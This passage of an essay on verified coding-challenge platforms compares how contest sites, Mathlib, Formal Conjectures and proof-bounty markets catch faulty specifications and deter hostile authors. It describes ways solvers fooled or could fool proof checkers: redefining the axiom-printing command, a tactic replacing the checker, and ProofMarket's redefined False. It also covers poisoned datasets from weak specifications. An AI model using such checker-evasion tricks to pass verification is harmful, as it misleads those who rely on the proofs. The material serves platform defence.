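Not everyone affected by a fault gets relief. In February 2025, problem 2066A had a faulty interactor, the program that exchanges messages with a contestant's program. A contestant complained in *Give our rating back please* (YuJiahe, 2025) that the fault had lowered their rating, and reported that the same had happened to many others.

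### Codewars and its votes

Codewars resembles the Arena more closely because ordinary users write its problems (kata). Users earn points called honor by solving and reviewing problems, and can publish their own once they have enough. New problems enter a beta stage, described in Codewars' *Beta Process*, in which other users solve them, report faults and vote.

Codewars gives reviewers two extra points for each beta problem they solve, to compensate for the risk that it is faulty, and one point each for voting on its quality and difficulty. According to Codewars' *Privileges*, votes from users with more privileges count for more. A problem leaves beta once it has enough votes, its authors have fixed all reported faults, and users agree on its difficulty. Codewars' *Kata Beta Process* also encourages solvers to try incorrect answers to check that the tests reject them.

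An older version of Codewars' *Criteria for Kata Approval and Retirement* set lower vote requirements for authors with more approved problems. For the easiest problems, an author with fewer than ten approved problems needed 12 votes with at least 80% satisfaction, while an author with 30 or more needed six votes. For the hardest problems listed, the requirements fell to five and three votes, with 70% satisfaction. Lower requirements make sense when few people can solve a problem, but they mean the hardest problems get the least scrutiny.

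Only people who have solved a problem can vote on it. In a discussion of the beta process, one problem author objected that the few people who solved the author's problem found it easy and rated its difficulty low, while everyone who failed had no say. Of the 73 people who had tried the problem, nine had solved it properly and three had passed by exploiting faults in its early tests.

The same rule would work badly for formal specifications. Nobody can solve an impossible challenge, so nobody could vote against it, though people could still report the fault in the comments. If a specification is weak, the voters would include people who benefited from its gaps. A platform should also let people vote if they have proved a challenge impossible or shown that it accepts a wrong output.

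### Proof tasks on Codewars and Proving for Fun

Codewars has proof tasks in both Coq and Lean. *Invitation to join the Codewars Coq Community, Round II* counted 74 Coq tasks, of which 54 had left beta. Task authors can choose which axioms each Coq task permits. Honest authors need this flexibility for some exercises, but a hostile author could permit an axiom that makes everything provable. A platform open to strangers should itself control which axioms are permitted.

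Codewars' *Lean* describes the three files the site used for Lean: one with any definitions the author provides, one for the solver's work and one that tests that work. The test file restated the theorem, cited the solver's proof by name and printed the axioms that proof used. In June 2020, Shu asked Lean users in *Verifying proof of a particular theorem* whether such a check could be made impossible to cheat. Patrick Massot replied that people had discussed the question for coding contests but had no "bullet-proof workflow".

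Others then described ways around the checks. Donald Sebastian Leung recalled that a solver could in principle redefine the command that prints the axioms. A separate checker, leanchecker, closed that loophole but had briefly had one of its own. Jannis Limperg warned that a Lean tactic could replace the checker program on the machine, and Sebastian Ullrich recommended running all of Lean in a sandbox. The Arena's first judge faced the same kinds of attack four years later. Nobody in the discussion, which was all about dishonest solvers, brought up the possibility of a dishonest author.

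Proving for Fun, a contest site developed by Maximilian Haslbeck and Simon Wimmer, avoids that question by leaving the statements to the organisers. Each problem has a file of definitions, a file that states the theorem to be proved, and a template. Solvers upload only the completed template. Isabelle checks all three files together, with a ten-second limit, and rejects unfinished proofs and extra axioms. In a sample problem, the organisers define "uno" as 1 and the solver proves that 1 equals "uno".

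Anyone who wants to run a contest on the site has to contact the developers. The site started with monthly contests in 2018, but since the second half of 2021 nearly all its new contests have been homework and exams for university courses. A lecturer can still write a wrong statement, but has no reason to do so on purpose and will hear about it from the students. However, the supply of problems depends on a few people, which would not suit a site meant to collect training data from the public.

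### Incentives and repairs

Contest authors have little to gain from a broken problem. Codeforces pays $300 for a round in its second division and $600 for one that covers both main divisions, regardless of who solves the problems. It used to withhold part of the fee if the authors' mistakes disrupted the contest. Authors can also lose standing with other users. In *Apology for faults in Codeforces Round 1098* (Sanae, 2026), an author reports that complaints after a round lowered their contribution score, which reflects other users' votes, from +91 to −92.

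An author on an open platform for verified code may profit from a gap in the specification, through a bounty or a poisoned dataset. Contest sites therefore provide good evidence about honest mistakes but little about deliberate flaws. They also have many strong contestants working on a problem at once, so an impossible problem quickly attracts attention, whereas a verified challenge may have only one solver.

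Contest sites can also repair a faulty test more easily than a verified challenge site can repair a faulty specification. They correct the test and rerun the old programs, and the contestants don't have to do anything. A proof applies to a particular specification, so changing the specification invalidates the proof, even if the program is still correct.

How much work this causes depends on the fault. Suppose `Old` and `New` are the two versions, each written as a condition on a whole function. If `Old` was over-strict and the correction only relaxes it, the platform can prove once that

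> for every f, Old f implies New f.

Combined with this, every existing proof becomes a proof of the new specification, and no solver has to do anything.

If `Old` was weak, the implication is false, because some programs that passed should now fail. Someone who submitted merge sort for the ascending-only challenge can keep the proof that the output is in order, but must also prove that it is a rearrangement of the input, which is impossible for the empty-list function. The platform can run the old programs on a few inputs to find obvious failures, but the rest count only as tested until someone supplies the missing proofs.

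Codewars has a similar difficulty with problems it has already approved. Under its current rules, moderators must retire a seriously flawed problem if they can't repair it without invalidating most solutions or changing the original idea. That rule would favour retiring a challenge with a weak specification when many people had exploited the gap. Retirement keeps new solvers away from the challenge, but its old solutions can still end up in a training set unless the platform withdraws them too.

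## How formal mathematics libraries keep their statements right

A definition in a formal mathematics library gets tested over years as other people build on it, whereas a contest problem gets most of its testing within a few hours. Volunteers write and maintain Mathlib, the main library for Lean, and many Lean benchmarks take their definitions from it.

### What Mathlib's reviewers read

Mathlib's reviewers don't have to check that proofs are correct, because Lean's kernel does. They may still ask for a shorter or faster proof, because volunteers will have to maintain it. But the kernel can't check whether a definition or theorem statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c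 and every n ≥ 3. It compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone who wants to add a large piece of mathematics usually discusses it first on the Lean community's chat server, then submits it on GitHub as a series of small pull requests (proposed changes), which are easier to review. In March 2023, for example, David Loeffler announced an 800-line proof of basic facts about the Riemann zeta function, and said in *Riemann zeta* (Loeffler, 2023) that he was "drip-feeding" it into the library.

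For each pull request, automatic checks compile the library with the change and look for common faults, such as a definition without an explanatory comment. Anyone may comment on the pull request. Reviewers, who are experienced contributors, can recommend accepting it, but only a maintainer can accept it. Reviewers ask whether the library already has the concept under another name, whether the definition is general enough, and whether it comes with basic lemmas, which are small theorems about how it behaves.

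Joseph Myers pointed out in Rute's thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025) that lemmas about a definition have two purposes. They help show that the definition means what its author intended, for which a few may be enough, and they make it convenient to prove significant results with the definition, which may take many more. A challenge author needs only enough lemmas for the first purpose.

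Mathlib accepts code written with AI, but contributors have to disclose that they used AI and understand the code well enough to discuss it with a reviewer. Tau Ceti is a newer library built on Mathlib. According to Lean's website, AI contributors both write and review its code, while people set its direction through roadmaps.

The Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection for the proof assistant Isabelle, works more like a scientific journal. Authors submit a complete development, editors referee it, and the accepted entry appears under the authors' names. The archive then keeps entries working as Isabelle changes. Mathlib's contributors try to agree on one definition of each concept, whereas entries in the archive may each have their own, as several do for graphs. This lets authors choose the definition that suits their work, but other people are less likely to encounter a mistake in a definition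 that only one entry uses.

### How later theorems test a definition

Mathlib's zeta function shows how this testing works. For complex numbers s with real part above 1, zeta is the infinite sum

> ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has no finite value elsewhere, but mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that ζ(s) = 0 only at negative even integers or at points with real part ½.

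Mathlib computes the extended Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), with a formula that divides by Γ(s/2). Γ(s/2) is undefined at s = 0, −2, −4 and so on, but Lean gives it the value 0 at these points. Lean also defines division by 0 as 0, so the formula gives 0 at all of them. This is correct at all of them except s = 0, where the true value is −½. The definition on an older Mathlib documentation page, *Definition of the Riemann zeta function*, therefore sets ζ(0) separately.

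If the author had forgotten to do this, the file would still have compiled, but the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false, because 0 would be a zero with real part 0. The mistake would have been exposed because nobody could have proved two theorems on the same page from the faulty definition. One gives the values of zeta at 0, −1, −2 and so on, including −½ at 0. The other is that zeta is differentiable everywhere except at 1, which would fail if the function jumped at 0.

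The differentiability theorem is a much stronger test when combined with Mathlib's proof that its function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part is above 1. A standard result in complex analysis implies that only one function, defined everywhere except at 1, has both properties, so Mathlib's function must be the Riemann zeta function at every point other than 1. A reader who understands those two theorems doesn't need to follow the complicated formula.

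### The missing clause at s = 1

None of this tests the value at 1. The function is mathematically undefined there, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere. The author wrote in the older documentation that the values at such points were not arbitrary, "but I haven't checked exactly what they are".

Loeffler announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that covered every complex number, including 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if Mathlib's zeta function happened to be 0 at 1, the statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the original statement was equivalent to the intended one, but Mathlib's version now excludes 1 anyway. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) tell the story in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and Artificial Wasteland's web page *The Twenty Lines* retells it with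 the details of the calculation.

The error was harmless only by luck, since its author hadn't known what value Lean assigns to zeta at the point where it is undefined. Later use would probably not have revealed the error, because theorems about zeta normally exclude that point. Finding it took readers who knew both the mathematics and Lean's convention of giving functions default values where they are undefined. Specifications for coding challenges are vulnerable to the same kind of error on inputs such as the empty string.

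A proof of a difficult theorem can also be evidence that the definitions in its statement are correct. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. The file that states the theorem is in the Tau Ceti library and imports more than 250,000 lines of it. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to Xena, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and he thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

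A proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence against some errors in the definitions it uses. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a given list. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a proof wouldn't reveal the error. Similarly, an accepted solution to a coding challenge doesn't reveal errors that make the specification easier to satisfy.

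### Formal Conjectures and Erdős Problem 124

Unproved statements lack even that evidence, and they make up most of Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, the open, expert-reviewed repository that had accepted 511 fixes by October 2026.

Where possible, contributors reuse definitions that other people have tested. The entry for the Riemann hypothesis, for example, uses Mathlib's statement, according to Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*. Many other problems involve concepts that Mathlib doesn't have yet. In December 2025 the repository contained more than 4,000 lines of its own supporting definitions and lemmas that were candidates for Mathlib. Google DeepMind was paying Yaël Dillies to work on this material, including basic lemmas for definitions that many of Paul Erdős's problems use, such as planar graphs. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of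 the Millennium Prize problems, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib by November 2026. A reviewer has to understand all the relevant definitions before judging the one-line statement that uses them.

AI provers help find mistakes in such collections. If a prover disproves a famous conjecture in a minute, someone should check the statement. Until recently a quick proof was just as suspicious, but AI systems now solve important open problems, so someone has to read the statement to find out whether an unexpected proof is a discovery or the result of a mistake in the statement.

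Erdős Problem 124 is a case where it was a bit of both. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version from Formal Conjectures to Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. The problem starts with several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3, for which

> 1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, 20 is 16 + 4, the sum of two powers of 4.

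The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, each base supplies its own 1 and there is a short proof. Sort all the powers by size and let M be any of them after the initial 1s. For a base d, let dᵏ be the first power that is at least M. The smaller powers of d add up to

> 1 + d + … + dᵏ⁻¹ = (dᵏ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (M − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least M − 1, by the condition on the bases. So each power is at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones. If the powers so far make every number from 0 to S, then including the next power M, which is at most S + 1, makes every number up to S + M. Repeating this step reaches every positive whole number, not just the large ones.

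The harder version does not allow 1, so the argument fails at the start. The bases must then also have no common factor, since sums of powers of 6 and 9, for example, are always multiples of 3. According to Terence Tao, Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and without that condition the problem follows from a known result. Alexeev concluded that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

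The wording in those two papers had the same gap as the Lean statement, so comparing them would not have revealed it. To notice it, a reader had to know the third paper or realize that the question was too easy to be what Erdős meant. On a platform for coding challenges, the author's description can be wrong in the same way, and there may be no other paper to consult.

### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

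The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 shows what a platform gains when one person writes the statement and another proves it. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's AI model Claude. It fills 175,187 Lean files and came without a paper explaining the mathematics. Outsiders could still establish within a day that it was correct, partly because they already had a statement they trusted.

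That statement came from Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll submitted their paper about it in March 2025, more than a year and a half before the proof. In December 2025 Elliot Glazer wrote in Rute's thread that people had thoroughly scrutinized the statement. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to fit a faulty proof.

Buzzard's blog post had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them for this one:

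| Question | What the communities reported |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, both found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

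For the third check, the community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, which gave Comparator the trusted reference it needs. For the fourth, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

The case also shows which definitions a reader can ignore. A critic, Nielsen, found that one condition deep inside the proof, meant to express something geometric, was defined as `True`, and concluded that the whole proof was an empty tautology. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled all the files, which took about 52 hours, and traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends. The condition was among them, but Schiller found no step that unpacked it to use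 its contents.

A trivial condition inside a proof can't make the conclusion false. Proving that 2 = 2 on the way to another theorem is pointless but harmless. The result would be in doubt if the condition had appeared in the theorem's statement, as the misleading `OnlyTheseChanged` does in the money transfer challenge. Schiller confirmed that the release did not redefine the hypothesis or the zeta function. Schiller also wrote out the hypothesis in full, without using Mathlib's name for it, and derived this version from Alpöge's theorem.

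Alpöge's release proves four more theorems, whose statements come from its own file. One is the Riemann hypothesis in slightly different notation, and Lean confirms that it is the same proposition as Mathlib's. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Mathlib defines these functions, but the release supplies the statements about their zeros, so readers can't rely on an earlier author for those statements. All five statements, with the release's definitions and the list of axioms, take up only about two dozen lines.

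Artificial Wasteland examines these lines by removing one clause at a time and proving in Lean what goes wrong without it. For instance, two of the statements about L-functions cover only points whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If they also included real part 0, both would be false, because some L-functions have zeros there.

Challenge authors could use the same method. For each clause, they would look for a wrong program that the specification rejects but would accept if that clause were removed. In the repaired sorting challenge, the function that always returns an empty list would pass without the rearrangement clause. If no such program exists for a clause, the clause may be redundant, or the author may have written it incorrectly. But removing clauses can't reveal one that was never written.

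A statement can change meaning when the library it depends on changes, even if its text stays the same. A shorter edition of the proof appeared five days after the original and uses a different version of Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, who checked it, found that some of the lower-level definitions differed and noted that nobody had formally checked whether the two versions of the statements were equivalent. A platform should therefore record the exact library version for each challenge and retest the specification before moving the challenge to a new version.

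### Statements generated from a list of laws

The *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition for AI solvers, avoids the problem of untrusted authors by having a program write every statement. It builds on the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started and which finished in December 2025, according to Lean's timeline. The project aimed to determine which of 4,694 simple equations, called laws, imply which others.

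The laws are about magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into one, with no further rules. Under the law x = x * y, combining x with anything gives x. This law implies x = x * x, since y may be x. The reverse implication is false. If the set contains only 0 and 1, and the operation returns the smaller of its two inputs, then x * x is always x, but 1 * 0 is 0, not 1.

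According to SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, the documentation for the competition's second stage, a solver receives two laws and has to decide whether the first implies the second. It submits a verdict with a Lean proof. The judge generates the statement to be proved by inserting the two laws into one of two templates:

An implication from one law to another is true if every magma that obeys the first law obeys the second, and false if some magma obeys the first but not the second.

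The solver never writes the theorem statement, and no contributor can add a misleading one to the competition. Organisers need to review only the two templates and the program that fills them in, but they have to do so carefully because a single mistake would affect every problem.

For technical reasons, the templates cover only magmas in Lean's lowest level of types. This excludes some extremely large sets, but it doesn't change which implications are true. If a large magma obeys the first law and breaks the second, only a few elements are needed to show the break. Those elements, together with everything the operation can build from them, form a much smaller magma that also obeys the first law and breaks the second, and this smaller magma fits in the lowest level.

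A coding platform could generate some challenges in the same way. A template might ask for a function that sorts records by a given field, or removes those that fail a given test, with the fields and tests taken from a reviewed list. This would supply plenty of training data at little risk, but the data would be repetitive, and most people who post a challenge want a program that no template covers.

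### What one-off challenges lack

Reviewers of a well-known conjecture can compare its formal statement with decades of published mathematics. Timothy Chow pointed out in Rute's thread that an ordinary lemma from a new paper is considerably harder to check, even when its author is honest and helpful, because an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version is the same theorem. According to Xena, of the 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers had to compare the code with the paper to find out.

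A coding challenge resembles an ordinary lemma. Its basic parts, such as `List.Perm`, may have thousands of users, but its author combines them in a new way, and usually nobody builds on the result. Once someone solves the challenge, its specification is no longer needed.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formal work is worth little if nobody uses it. They describe how the original team on a project to formalize a sphere-packing theorem threw away AI-generated code because cleaning it up was more trouble than redoing the work. They are mainly concerned with the value of such code for mathematics. When a specification goes unused, its mistakes also stay hidden.

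A platform can imitate later use by asking for follow-up theorems. These are facts that ought to follow from the specification alone, whatever program a solver writes. For the repaired sorting challenge, one of them is that the output has the same length as the input:

```lean
theorem same_length (xs ys : List Nat) (h : Sorts xs ys) :
    ys.length = xs.length := h.2.length_eq
```

The proof applies a library theorem about rearrangements to the rearrangement clause of `Sorts`. No proof exists under the ascending-only specification, because that specification allows [] as an output for [3, 1, 2].

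For the money transfer, a follow-up theorem could state that the sender's and receiver's balances add up to the same total as before, provided that the accounts differ and the sender can afford the payment. The original specification does not imply this theorem because it places no condition on the sender's balance. The version with the hidden exception `h₄` does not imply it either. Random tests would almost never trigger that exception, but a proof has to cover every permitted amount, so an attempted proof fails at the exception.

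But this theorem would not reveal that a program could take Cy's money, because it mentions only the two accounts in the transfer. Mathlib's definitions are reliable because people with different purposes have proved many theorems about them. A platform would need several follow-up theorems for each challenge, and at least some should come from people other than the author.

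## Review, reputation and deposits for challenge authors

Nearly every test for a weak specification needs someone other than the author to supply an example, a second version or a follow-up theorem. So a platform must decide who may write a specification, who checks it, and what each of them loses if the specification is wrong.

### Five ways to assign the writing

| Who writes the specification | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
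|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Wages for every challenge | Requests wait for staff time | Few challenges, and staff make mistakes too |
| Anyone, with review | An expert's time for every challenge | Until a reviewer is free | Reviewers overlook missing clauses |
| Authors with a good record | Little, once they qualify | None for them, long for newcomers | An author can use a good record to pass one bad challenge |
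| Two independent authors | Twice the writing, plus a comparison | Hours, or longer if the versions differ | Both may misread the description, or be the same person |
| The sponsor who pays for the solution | Almost nothing for the platform | None | Other people also rely on the result |

CLEVER reports spending about 40 minutes writing and reviewing each specification. At that rate, one staff member would need about four months to specify 1,000 challenges. Half of CLEVER's specifications were still flawed. Staff have little reason to leave a gap in a specification deliberately, but they often have to guess what someone else's request means.

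When outsiders write the specifications and experts review them, the number of available experts limits how much the platform can publish. Experts also miss mistakes, as the hundreds of later fixes to Formal Conjectures show. The platform should choose the reviewer, because a hostile author would choose an accomplice. Reviewers should write down the correct outputs for a few inputs before they read the specification, so that its wording doesn't influence them.

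Using two authors saves expert time when their versions agree. In the VERINA comparison, people had to inspect only about a fifth of the pairs. Comparing the two versions exposes hidden exceptions such as `h₄` in the money transfer, but not gaps in the description that both authors repeat.

A sponsor has a good reason to avoid a weak specification, because they might have to pay for a useless program. An impossible specification costs the sponsor much less, because nobody can claim the bounty. The sponsor's money also doesn't protect people who later run the program or train a model on it.

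Many sponsors would be poor challenge authors. In *Is there a bounty system?* (Khoriaty, 2024), a discussion among Lean users, Mac Malone argued that an automatic bounty protects buyers who lack the expertise to vet a seller's work. Such buyers probably can't vet a formal specification either.

A platform can combine these arrangements. For example, it could let sponsors write specifications for programs that only they will use, but require a second author before a challenge enters a training set.

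### What a good record is worth

A record of good challenges is some evidence of skill. But an author who gets 14% of specifications wrong still has a 5% chance of writing 20 in a row without a mistake. The record also looks better than it should if nobody has noticed the author's weak specifications.

A good track record is poor evidence of honesty, because a hostile author can behave well until cheating becomes more profitable. Suppose an author must post 20 good challenges to become exempt from review, and each costs $5 to produce with an AI model's help. The exemption then costs the author $100, or less if the good challenges earn money. Requiring 200 challenges would make the attack more expensive, but would also make honest newcomers wait ten times as long.

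It is safer to give authors with a good record only limited privileges. For example, the platform could review their challenges faster but still give a full review to one in ten, chosen at random, and to every challenge with a large bounty.

Votes are easier to fake than good challenges. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) examined posts in which users of the programming site discussed reputation fraud, and found six kinds. Users most often mentioned voting rings, whose members vote for one another, followed by fraud involving bounties. This ranking reflects what users noticed, not how common each kind was. In one case, students had reportedly created dozens of accounts to ask bad questions, answer them with mostly plagiarized text and vote for the results. On the Arena, a ring could both solve its own trivial challenges and vote for them.

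### Why new accounts are a problem

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the attack and proved how hard it is to prevent. He considers a network whose members know each other only through messages, with no trusted authority to identify them. In such a network, two accounts can directly show that they belong to different people only by doing something together that one person could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once.

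Douceur proved four limits on this kind of test:

- Someone with 100 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as 100 members.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one person can pass as any number of members, by reusing the same computer for each test.
- If a newcomer needs existing members to vouch for them, a large enough group of conspirators can vouch for unlimited false accounts.
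- Even one attacker with minimal resources can create several accounts if different members test newcomers at different times.

People can join a website at any time, so the second limit alone rules out puzzles as a defence. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers and about eleven approaches, and also finds no general solution.

Douceur's result allows for an authority that identifies people. The Arena's operator could act as that authority by requiring a payment card or a university address, though some people have several of each. Charging money also works better than setting puzzles, if the platform keeps the money. If it refunds a deposit as soon as it approves an account, the attacker can use the same money to open another.

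If new accounts remain free, the platform has to treat newcomers worse than established members. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models this as a game in which randomly paired strangers choose whether to cooperate. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1.

When players can't change their names, everyone can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the last round, so players don't gain by cheating. If they can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players for a while. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation.

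For challenge authors, dues could mean a full review, a low limit on bounties and a long wait before their work enters a training set. Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers but excludes people who would gain little from joining, such as a volunteer with one problem to post. The other is a certificate that gives each person a single permanent pseudonym on the site without revealing who they are, though somebody still has to make sure that nobody gets two.

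Paying members to recruit others also creates opportunities for abuse. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) studies rewards for a chain of people who pass a question along until somebody answers it. If everyone on the successful chain gets a reward, no rule can prevent both false accounts and collusion by groups of three or more. This result doesn't apply to flat fees for reviewers, so they are a safer choice than referral commissions.

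### ProofMarket and the bounty on False

ProofMarket, a website for the proof assistant Coq, paid bitcoin for proofs. Anyone could post a problem, with or without a bounty, and solvers could also set a price for revealing a proof. Its founder, Yoichi Hirai, reproduced pages of the site from January 2014 in a talk in *Blockchains* (Hirai, 2017).

To test the site's security, Hirai had offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Somebody claimed the reward on 3 January 2014. The winning solution defined a new type with one element, also named the type `False`, and gave that element as the proof. The site's news page called the reward "well deserved" and announced a new bounty on `False`.

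The trick worked because the judge let solvers change what a statement meant, not because the solver had found a contradiction in Coq. The solver later wrote to Hirai that they still hoped to find one. Hirai concluded that "anything was provable" and closed the site.

Other accounts are more dramatic. Kevin Buzzard recalled in Khoriaty's discussion that people claimed all the bounties whenever somebody proved a falsehood, and his impression was that the operators eventually gave up. *Mathematics as a service* (2020) gives a second-hand account that the site closed because of consistency bugs in its checker. Ilmārs Cīrulis remembered earning about five euros' worth of bitcoin there. Hirai's pages confirm only one payment for a proof of `False`, from a bounty Hirai set up for that purpose.

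ProofMarket also accepted problems from anonymous authors. It advised anyone with a question about such a problem to post a revised version, because there was nobody to ask what the original meant.

### How one contradiction collects every bounty

A real contradiction would have been much more expensive, because anyone who can prove `False` can prove every other statement too. In Lean, this takes one line:

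```lean
theorem collect (f : List Nat → List Nat) (h : False) : Spec f := h.elim
```

Someone with a proof of `False` can prove that any function meets any specification, so the same proof works for every challenge on the site. If a platform has 500 bounties of $200 each, a single flaw in its judge that lets someone prove `False` is therefore worth $100,000 to whoever finds it.

Such flaws do occur. *A proof of false in Coq* used a bug that made a fast evaluation command give wrong results for types with more than 255 constructors (the basic ways of building their elements). Coq's developers have since fixed the bug.

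The problem arose on TheoremMarketplace, announced two days after the Arena, in its first week. Its developer described the marketplace in *blockchain theorem bounties* (Fomin, 2024). Sponsors deposit money in a smart contract, a blockchain program that makes payments automatically. A separate checker determines whether a proof is valid and sends the result to the contract. The marketplace used play money from the start and still did in January 2026. When Kim Morrison suggested a bounty on `False` to attract attackers, Geoffrey Irving asked whether every bounty wasn't already a bounty for `False`.

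Bolton Bailey proposed delaying every payment by about a week. If anybody proved `False` during that time, control of the money would pass to a group of trusted people. A week would have been long enough to catch the kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which a Lean user traced three days after the disproof was published. But the delay helps only if people can read the proofs before the payment is made, and the sponsors have to trust the group that would take control of the money.

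A waiting period also gives people time to object that a solution exploits a weak specification. Someone has to judge such an objection, whereas a proof of `False` is an obvious reason to stop a payment.

### Commitment before publication

If proofs become public before the platform has recorded who wrote them, someone can copy a proof and claim the bounty first. On a blockchain, a copier may get their claim processed before the original by paying a higher fee.

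Adam Kurkiewicz suggested that solvers first publish a hash of their proof, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal it, and publish the proof itself only after the blockchain has recorded the hash. The earliest matching hash wins. The hash should cover the solver's payment address as well as the proof. Otherwise, a copier could submit the same hash first and later claim the proof as their own.

Proofgold, a cryptocurrency for formal mathematics that launched in 2020, requires authors to publish a commitment before they publish a proof. According to *Payment Channels with Proofs*, by Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, an author waits roughly 12 hours between the two. Anyone who copies the proof must make a new commitment and wait another 12 hours, by which time the original should be on the record. The whole process takes about a day.

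On an ordinary website, the operator can record the order of submissions, but solvers have to trust the operator not to steal their work. Commitments would remove the need for that trust. They would also protect people who report faults, since a report can be worth money too.

### A faulty definition on Proofgold

In each of Proofgold's first 5,000 blocks (batches of transactions), its software placed a bounty on a computer-generated statement. Some of these statements were easy, according to *Proofgold* (Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2022). One looked complicated but ended with the claim that a set equals itself, so most of its conditions were irrelevant.

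Another group of problems was about loops, which are sets with an operation that resembles multiplication but need not obey all the usual rules. A loop must have an identity element, which acts like the number 1, but the definition did not require this element to be in the set. Each problem claimed that no loop had certain properties, and the mistake made all these claims easy to disprove.

Proofgold pays a bounty to whoever proves a statement or its negation, so anyone who noticed the error could have taken the money. A Proofgold developer collected it and moved it to corrected versions of the problems. This fix depended on an honest person finding the error and on loops having a well-known definition, whereas a private specification might have no standard definition to correct it against.

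Proofgold also keeps its theories separate, so a contradiction between the axioms of one theory does not affect bounties in another. This would not have helped here, because the definition could be wrong even if the axioms were consistent. It also would not help against a bug in the proof checker, which all the theories share.

### Do bounties help?

Mario Carneiro, a Lean expert, objected to TheoremMarketplace, arguing that money makes people think first about how to cheat. Volunteers answer most questions on the Lean community's chat server, and Carneiro thought a bounty could reduce the chance of a satisfactory answer. Niels Voss was less worried as long as the sums stayed small, because occasional thefts would at least reveal how attackers exploit Lean.

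Kyle Miller raised a different objection in Khoriaty's discussion. He said that if several people work on the same problem and only the first gets paid, the others risk working unpaid, which an ordinary contract would prevent. Bailey replied that a bounty saves the buyer from negotiating with a particular person, and suggested auctioning the exclusive right to claim it for a fixed period. Malone added that the race encourages speed, and that a public bounty reaches people the buyer doesn't know.

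The evidence is inconclusive. By early 2025, people had placed over 13,000 bounties on Proofgold and collected almost 3,000, which shows that a proof market can keep running. But many of the early problems were meaningless, and the rewards were in Proofgold's own currency. ProofMarket's best-documented payment went to someone who had fooled its judge. TheoremMarketplace can't provide evidence of how people behave when real money is at stake.

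A platform can also attract useless work by paying for the wrong thing. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) describes such a flaw in Mathcoin, a proposed market for bets on mathematical statements. A bet on a new statement initially costs 0.5 and pays 1 if somebody proves it. A user could post a trivial statement, bet on it, prove it at once and double their money at the expense of a public fund. Paying authors whenever somebody solves their challenge would similarly encourage them to post trivial challenges and solve them themselves.

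### How large a deposit deters a hostile author?

Instead of paying authors for success, a platform can make them risk something if they fail. Suppose an author gains G from a bad specification if nobody notices it, and loses a deposit B if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, the author's expected profit is

> (1 − p)G − pB.

The deposit deters an author who cares only about money if pB is greater than (1 − p)G, which means

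> B > G(1 − p)/p.

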